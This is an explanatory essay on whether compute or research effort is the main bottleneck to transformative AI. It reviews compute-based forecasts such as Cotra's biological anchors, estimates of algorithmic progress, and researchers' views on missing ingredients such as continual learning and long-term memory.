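# Is research effort or compute the bottleneck to transformative AI, and what would partly capable systems deliver?

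## What do research effort, compute and missing ingredients mean?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the pace of science on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, largely because they disagree about what mainly limits progress. Some think it is computing power, or "compute". Others think it is research effort, the thinking and engineering that people or AI put into finding better methods.

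Suppose an AI laboratory can have either ten times more researchers with the same chips, or ten times more chips with the same researchers. Ten times more researchers might produce ten times more ideas, but each idea would get a tenth of the chips for testing. With ten times more chips, the laboratory could test ideas at a larger scale and train a much larger final model, but the ideas would be no better. Someone who thinks good ideas are rare but easy to recognise will want the researchers, while someone who thinks plausible ideas are plentiful, and that only tests using a lot of compute can separate the good from the bad, will want the chips.

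In this debate, an ingredient is an ability, or the method that produces it, that AI needs to reach a given level. It is "missing" if scaling up present methods will not supply it. Lasting learning from experience after deployment is one candidate. If such an ingredient is missing, more chips produce a bigger model that still lacks it, and more researchers help only if one of them finds it.

### From an idea to a deployed model

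A new model starts with ideas for improvement, such as a different network design or a better mix of training text. Researchers write the code and try each idea on a small model, which may occupy a few chips for hours or days. Many ideas fail at this stage. Researchers test the rest in larger experiments, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Once the laboratory has decided which changes to use, it commits a large block of chips to the final training run, often for weeks or months. Then it deploys the model, and every answer takes more computation.

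Laboratories use compute for several jobs. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas before or alongside the final training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model that the laboratory deploys. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the trained model. The same chips can, to some extent, do any of these jobs, so a laboratory that uses more chips for one has fewer for the others.

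*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws the same process as a diagram of inputs and outputs. In the diagram, training compute directly raises an AI model's capabilities, while experiment compute and inference compute help produce better methods. Inference compute helps by running AI agents, which now write code and run experiments, work that a laboratory once had to pay people to do. Research effort therefore includes the work of AI agents but not the experiment compute used to test their ideas. Economists sometimes combine effort and experiment compute into one quantity, research input. A finding that more research input speeds up progress doesn't show whether the effort or the experiment compute was responsible.

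Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it counts both more chips and better methods. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability. A method that reaches the same level with a third of the operations triples algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory trains on 3 times as many chips for the same length of time, with methods 3 times as efficient, its effective compute is 9 times as large. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites similar estimates of real growth, with compute increasing 3.6 times and efficiency 3.0 times each year, which multiply to about 10.7.

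This multiplication assumes that the old method could have done whatever a better method does, given more computation. If so, the improvement can be expressed as an equivalent amount of computation. But that equivalence means very little when a new method does something the old one could not have done with any affordable amount of computation, and a missing ingredient would be such a case.

### Two measures of capability

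Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up requires a scale that outlasts any single benchmark, since benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who took different tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of about 145, but a model that moves from 140 to 150 goes from 25% to 72% on one and only from 39% to 59% on the other. The units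 are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a model's ECI score can shift when new results for other models come in, that developers can optimise for the benchmarks, and that a highly specialised system may get a low score despite excelling in its own field. The scale is linear by construction, so equal gains in ECI need not mean equal gains in usefulness.

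The time horizon has more natural units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always fails on another third and is inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine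 learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack, and the human times are those of newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who know it well. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

When the ECI first appeared, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and neither includes a threshold for transformative AI.

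### Forecasts that follow the chips

Older forecasts don't use such measures and instead estimate when enough computing power will be affordable. The classic example is *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec started from the retina because it was the part of the nervous system he could best compare with a program. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to pass that figure within about a decade, but thought nobody would waste such a machine on imitating one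 person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s if computing kept improving at the same rate.

Moravec's historical evidence was what he called the long stall. He wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because research budgets per machine shrank as fast as computers improved. Power then rose to over 100 MIPS by 1997, and machines began to read text and recognise speech. The timing fits his case, but methods changed in the same years, from hand-written rules to programs that learned from examples. Moravec also credited the progress of computer chess partly to "a handful of good ideas".

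In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a far more careful version in *Draft report on AI timelines*, though she said its numbers were still in flux. She asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could afford that much. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the report lists her reasons for treating compute as the bottleneck. One is that many successful designs had existed for decades but became competitive only when researchers got more compute.

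To estimate the compute required, Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six estimates, called the "biological anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that does as much computation as a brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs to go through to show whether a small change to it has helped. Cotra called this the effective horizon length, which is different from METR's time horizon.

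| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
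| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that every anchor was far too low. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was some 300 billion times higher.

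To close that gap, Cotra extended three trends. She projected that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. These projections gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Her summary in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) also gives about 15% by 2036.

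Six years on, Cotra's median forecast looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but underestimated how fast methods would improve. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, partly because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards a transformative model. Her rate was equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 30% a year, whereas the later estimate for frontier AI is 200%. With updated figures, a successor to her model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Methods were thus the main source of error in her compute-based forecast, but this does not show that research effort was the scarce input, since finding better methods also took compute for experiments.

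### Forecasts that wait for discoveries

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, thought that the whole approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he answered Cotra through imagined conversations that begin with Moravec. He argued that the arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given state of knowledge requires. Only the supply of computing power is easy to graph. As knowledge accumulates, the hardware requirement falls while the supply rises, and at some point the supply meets the requirement. But in his view nobody can plot how the requirement falls over time, and a better estimate of the brain's computation does not help.

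Yudkowsky argues against using the brain's computation even as a rough guide to when AI will arrive, because the same reasoning would apply to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He says they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more plausible than comparing their energy use only because people know less about how either one computes.

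Cotra's model included better methods as a steady fall in the compute required. Yudkowsky replied that the builders would take a different route from the one she imagined, rather than the same route with less compute. If better methods only reduce the compute required by as much as Cotra assumed, he argued, then the techniques of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. He found that absurd. This is his strongest argument, because it challenges the rate at which effective compute converts better methods into extra computing power. But it is a thought experiment. Nobody in the dialogue does the calculation, and Yudkowsky leaves his opponents' answer blank.

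Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method more modestly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. On this reading, Cotra estimated what a brute-force route would require, and a cleverer route would only bring the date forward. This reasonably supports using the report as a soft upper limit, but it doesn't support 2050 as a best guess. Even the upper limit fails if brute force does not work.

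So far, Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than his reasons. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new paradigm if the old one was slow. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that no such shift had occurred by early 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable, much as Cotra had expected. The main exception it allows is the change around 2024, when models began to use more inference compute on each problem. Whether that counts as a new method or as more of the old one is partly a matter of definition. Yudkowsky had also allowed that AI might well use familiar techniques if it arrived as early as 2025, in which case Cotra's forecast must have failed somewhere else.

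### Questions that are often run together

The two schools were arguing about a date, which depends on several separate factors. One is what limits the pace today. Given the current mix of people, AI agents and chips, the question is whether a laboratory would gain more from another good researcher or from the chips that the same money would buy.

The bottleneck could change once AI does the research. Copies of a capable model might multiply research effort much faster than anyone can build data centres, so experiment compute could become the scarce input even if talent is scarce now. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute among the possible bottlenecks, along with the inference compute that runs the copies. They also list human labour, because AI might handle most of the work and still lack research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

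Whether present methods can reach transformative AI at all is a separate question from what limits progress today. Someone can believe that chips limit progress now and also that present methods will level off before reaching transformative AI, in which case a rising ECI is little evidence of when it will arrive. Others may think present methods would suffice but still expect a long wait for the compute, as Cotra did in 2020.

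## How much past progress came from compute, and how much from better methods?

Economists often use growth accounting to explain why an economy grew. They measure how much labour and capital increased, work out how much growth those increases explain, and attribute the rest to better technology. AI researchers similarly estimate how much physical compute went into each model and count any gain in capability that compute doesn't explain as an improvement in methods.

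Researchers express the gain from better methods as a rise in algorithmic efficiency. A new method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Researchers often judge language models by their "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method using compute C/f(C) matches the old method using compute C. Most earlier work assumed that f was the same number for small and large models.

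*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, cites a 2013 review by Grace of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem. The review found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, though Grace thought these figures were optimistic because fast-moving problems attract attention. Hernandez and Brown themselves found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. Cotra relied on this estimate.

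### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted an equation relating performance to compute and date across hundreds of past models, and used the effect of the date to calculate the gain in efficiency. They concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 3-fold each year (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 64). The estimate covers only pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text.

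Anson Ho has since criticised this estimate himself in a review for Epoch AI's newsletter, where he points out that his equation assumed all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical fit cannot easily separate the two advantages. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and draw a line through them. This requires fewer assumptions, but there may be only a handful of such models, and some lines have implied gains of 30,000 times a year. Across the published estimates for pretraining, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

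Ho's best guess is now a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it also covers post-training, when developers later refine a model with selected examples and reinforcement learning.

Estimates of progress in pretraining can miss a lot because they leave out post-training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released data on how well the company's successive models predict unseen text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The philosopher Toby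 Ord suspects that the shape of the graph of these results is a measurement artefact, so the inference is uncertain. But it fits Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, a break with the earlier trend that Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes.

The highest estimate, from the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. One commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match such models with far less compute by using methods that were already standard. The estimate is relevant to how soon a follower can match a leader, but it probably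 overstates how fast the best methods improve.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers train all the models themselves. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying these gives a 44-fold gain, but the measured joint gain was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying gains measured separately can therefore exaggerate the total.

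The table sets these estimates side by side. The rates for Cunningham and colleagues and for small models are conversions from cumulative gains.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, from a statistical fit to past models | About 3 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss, 2019–2026 (700-fold in total) | About 2.5 times |
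| Patel and Han | Pretraining experiments with public designs and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the typical compute of notable models, 2012–2023 | About 2.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, for small models | About 1.3 times |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All of training, best guess | About 10 times (2 to 50) |
| The LessWrong post | Catch-up with existing models | Up to 60 times |

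Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by efficiency, so each one's share of the growth is calculated with logarithms. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, better methods account for 42% of the growth. Their share is 60% at Ho's best guess of 10 for efficiency, and ranges from 32% to 72% across his whole interval. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether compute or better methods contributed more.

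### Which changes carried the gain

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods became 10 times as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs look fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the efficiency gain to particular inventions.

The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The largest gain, 87%, came from changing where the network applies normalisation, a step that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, gave 67%, and a better way of encoding word order gave 44%. Choosing among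 common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from an older design to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts depend on one another, so an old part may work worse in a modern model than it did in its original setting.

The older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads text one piece after another. A transformer can process a whole passage in parallel, using a mechanism called attention to relate each piece to the others. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which took more compute to reach. In both designs, the part of the loss that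 training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from 10 times more. A transformer without the main refinements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, which suggests that those refinements helped by a similar factor at every size.

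The other change that mattered more at scale was a new rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a laboratory with ten times more compute make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times, which is now called the "Chinchilla" rule. The two rules give similar results within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge for larger models.

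Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Measured in logarithms, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the two scale-dependent changes, together account for 88%. At 10^16 operations the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law implies for hardware over a decade. A small laboratory would therefore have gained far less than a large one from the same published inventions.

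The total is fragile because it rests on an extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude, and the final experiments took only three days on eight graphics chips. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% but kept the measured result at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so it is reasonable to trust the ranking of the changes more than the total. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises an earlier version of the paper, which put the share of those two changes at 91% at 2025 levels of compute.

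Even at 3,360-fold, the reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Better data may explain some of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes most of the progress to better data. He describes 2022 to 2024 as mainly a period of scaling up models and data, and thinks new optimisers, network designs and reinforcement learning have begun to contribute more since then. Ho thinks both data and scale matter. He notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that inventions whose benefits depend on scale cannot easily explain this improvement.

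### Why the split is partly arbitrary

If a method's benefit depends on compute, the credit it gets depends on whether it was adopted before or after compute grew. Suppose a laboratory replaces an LSTM with a transformer and also raises its training compute 27-fold. On the fitted curves, that increase widens the transformer's advantage from 7.9-fold to 29-fold, so an LSTM would need about 780 times the original compute to match the final model.

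If the laboratory changes the design first, the new design contributes a factor of 7.9 and the extra chips a further factor of about 99. If it buys the chips first, they contribute a factor of 27 and the new design a further factor of 29. The laboratory starts and ends with the same models either way, but the new design's share of the gain is 31% in the first case and 51% in the second. More measurement would not settle which share is right, because part of the gain requires both the design and the chips.

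The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which are transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Nothing new is invented in this example after the first year, and the apparent progress comes from using increasing amounts of compute with a design that scales better than an LSTM.

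Some methods matter mainly because they let developers use more compute. As Patel and Han point out, large training runs can fail because the updates to the network explode or vanish, because memory runs out or because training becomes too slow. Much research on model design has removed such obstacles. These methods may save hardly any compute in a small experiment, but a larger run might be impossible without them.

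Better data can hide compute in a similar way. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and needed only 3% of BERT's training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

### Did the transformer have to wait for hardware?

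The efficiency figures measure how much compute an invention saved, not whether its inventors needed better hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used in each original paper's experiments, where the paper gave enough detail.

All the models in the 2017 transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 operations, a few per cent of what GPT-2 later needed. The work used one machine with eight P100 chips, whose combined speed, by Barnett's figures, is less than a tenth of that of a single H100, a later Nvidia chip. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than GPT-2's training run used. The share is also about half if the limit is eight H100s.

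Barnett counts only published experiments. He leaves out most failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, as well as post-training and the secret methods of closed laboratories. But researchers with less compute might have found the same things with smaller experiments. A larger problem here is that Barnett counts every innovation equally. If one or two inventions produced most of the gain, as Gundlach and colleagues conclude, which innovations fall below a compute limit matters much more than how many do.

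Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. His essay making this case is unfinished, but Patel (2026) reports the claim in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel adds that many researchers had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and to carry information across long passages. He uses the case to argue that AI research contains many easy discoveries that a persistent researcher with knowledge of neighbouring fields could make.

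The hardware figures make the claim plausible, although it is one researcher's hindsight, told second-hand, and a design looks more obvious once everybody uses it. Barnett cites an estimate that chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the same computing speed would have cost roughly 1.7 times as much two years earlier. Several laboratories could surely have afforded eight chips' worth of computing at that price. A several-fold gain in small experiments would also have been easy to notice. The bottleneck in this case seems to have been the idea, or the decision to try it.

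But a transformer invented earlier would have been less useful. Compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so models two years earlier would have had about a seventeenth as much. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would have been 2.5 to 3 times smaller with that much compute. Hardware probably limited the transformer's usefulness more than its invention. This is compatible with Cotra's observation that many successful designs became competitive only after researchers got more compute.

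The Chinchilla rule gives less support to the view that good ideas can come from small experiments. Later researchers traced the error of Kaplan and colleagues partly to the small size of their models, along with mistakes in how they counted parameters and set up training. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory that tests every idea on small models first would discard such methods.

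Barnett's trend suggests that discoveries are requiring more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continued, the typical one in 2028 would take 10^24 operations. But the largest training runs have grown faster, so the experiments behind a typical innovation now take a smaller fraction of the compute used to train the models that adopt it. The trend may also only reflect researchers using the chips they have.

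DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of what a laboratory with limited chips can do. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The comparison favours DeepSeek, since Llama has a reputation for inefficiency. According to the same article, DeepSeek's most useful innovations work best at scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates such compute-dependent innovations from those that help at any scale. In experiments with small models, combining innovations that help at any scale improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times. That gain is useful to a laboratory with few chips, but it equals about one year's progress at the rate Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated.

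### From past gains to the next discovery

Growth accounting supports the prediction that if physical compute stopped growing, the measured improvement in methods would probably slow too, because some of that improvement came from using existing methods at a larger scale. A forecast that holds compute fixed but assumes efficiency will keep tripling every year may therefore include gains that require more compute. The size of this error is unknown because it depends on the same long extrapolation as the total of 3,360.

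The average rate is a poor guide to when the next large invention will come. If two changes produced most of the gain over eleven years, a smooth curve hides long periods of small improvements. Two events are too few to estimate how often such changes occur, or whether they are becoming rarer. Pachocki thinks they could soon become more frequent. He notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027, with AI doing much of the research. But he attributes the steep improvement of OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

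Efficiency figures also leave out how much compute researchers used to make each discovery. Barnett suggests comparing that compute with the gain from each innovation to estimate the return on research compute, but he has not done so. Efficiency figures also can't account for a missing ingredient, because it has no meaningful equivalent in compute.

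## Do current systems lack ingredients that only new research can supply?

Several prominent researchers think that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, lack something that more compute won't supply. A new employee, they point out, can become useful within months, from little experience, and keeps improving. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it still makes mistakes that a competent person would not. The researchers disagree about the cause, and so about what someone would have to discover.

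### What the sceptics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling". In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he says companies loved scaling because it was a safe investment, since they could add compute and data to a known recipe and expect a better model. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expects a return to research, "just with big computers". According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing.

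Sutskever thinks the missing ingredient is reliable generalisation, the ability to apply lessons from one situation to another. He describes a model that, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains. Yet the same model may do very well on hard programming tests. He compares it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and knows every standard technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Part of the explanation may be that developers want good test results and so design training exercises that resemble the tests.

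Evolution may have given people a head start, and Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming more efficiently than models do, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. Their efficiency is good evidence that a better way exists, but it doesn't show that this way is easy to find or needs little compute. Sutskever allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. He has ideas about the underlying principle but declined to discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

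Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward, thinks language models lack the ability to learn on the job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) summarises his argument that scaling won't fix this, so somebody will need a new architecture that can. In his view, such a system would need no separate training phase and would make present methods obsolete. Sutton also wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay arguing that general methods that exploit more computation usually beat attempts to copy human thinking. He wants systems to use that computation to learn from their own experience instead of from human text.

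Patel has replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitating people can be a starting point for learning from experience. He compares imitation to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end. He expects language models to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the general abilities of a person, and then to build successors along Sutton's lines. On this view, Sutton could be right about the best design but wrong that it has to come before AGI.

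Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to what the models predict. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and a similar model for video would have to predict individual pixels, most of which don't matter. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its observations into a more abstract form and predicts in that form. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used one version, V-JEPA 2, to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun wants to pair such a model with a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and applies those lessons elsewhere.

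Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks current systems lack the learning algorithm of the human cortex, which he believes is fairly simple but which nobody has yet worked out. He points out that the instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and that evolution had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People with that same design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks language models get their abilities from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing knowledge but offers no clear way past it. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system built on the new algorithm. He expects superintelligence within about two years of the first results that look relevant, and perhaps much sooner.

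If Byrnes is right, compute is not the bottleneck. But the brain shows only that such an algorithm exists. A short genome can specify a complicated system, and the first working version might run very inefficiently. Neuroscientists have searched for the algorithm for decades without finding it, so the argument gives little reason to expect it soon. Byrnes tends to say 5 to 25 years.

In March 2026 even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would bet that an undiscovered architecture will bring a gain as large as the transformer's over the LSTM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, presents this as an admission that scaling has failed, but in the words he quotes, Altman predicted only that a better architecture exists, not that AI will fall short of human level without it. The comparison is also ambiguous,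 because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was largely that it made better use of compute.

Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton have each founded a company to pursue the research they think is missing. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion by November 2025. LeCun founded AMI Labs, and Sutton started Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutskever thinks AI now has more companies than ideas, and that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. His examples include AlexNet, which used two graphics chips, and the transformer.

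Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. A company with 50 promising ideas needs compute to find the next transformer among them. He also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that large companies split their research compute among many projects. Both points can be true, because a missing idea may take little compute to think of and demonstrate once, but far more to pick out from the other candidates.

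### The main candidates

The sceptics' broad complaints are easier to judge when broken down into the specific abilities that current systems are said to lack. For each ability, some failure seems to show that systems lack it, and developers have found at least a partial workaround.

**Continual learning** is lasting improvement from experience after deployment. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters when training ends, so the model will probably repeat a mistake unless its input contains a warning. Further training on each new experience risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons overwrite old skills. Sutton calls this "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. For now, AI agents save notes and documents to consult later, and developers train the next model partly on what earlier models produced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein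 et al., 2026) notes that some people already call this continual learning in the widest sense. Sutskever instead imagines a superintelligence that starts out like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little, and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one.

**Long-term memory** is the narrower ability to store particular facts and events and recall them later, whether or not they improve any skill. A language model can't use the parts of a conversation that no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Longer windows help, but attention in a standard transformer compares every piece of text with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba, the work grows only in proportion to length. The other common remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a store of documents and copies the relevant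 ones into its window. This works well for facts that somebody wrote down, but less well for things an experienced employee remembers only when a similar problem turns up.

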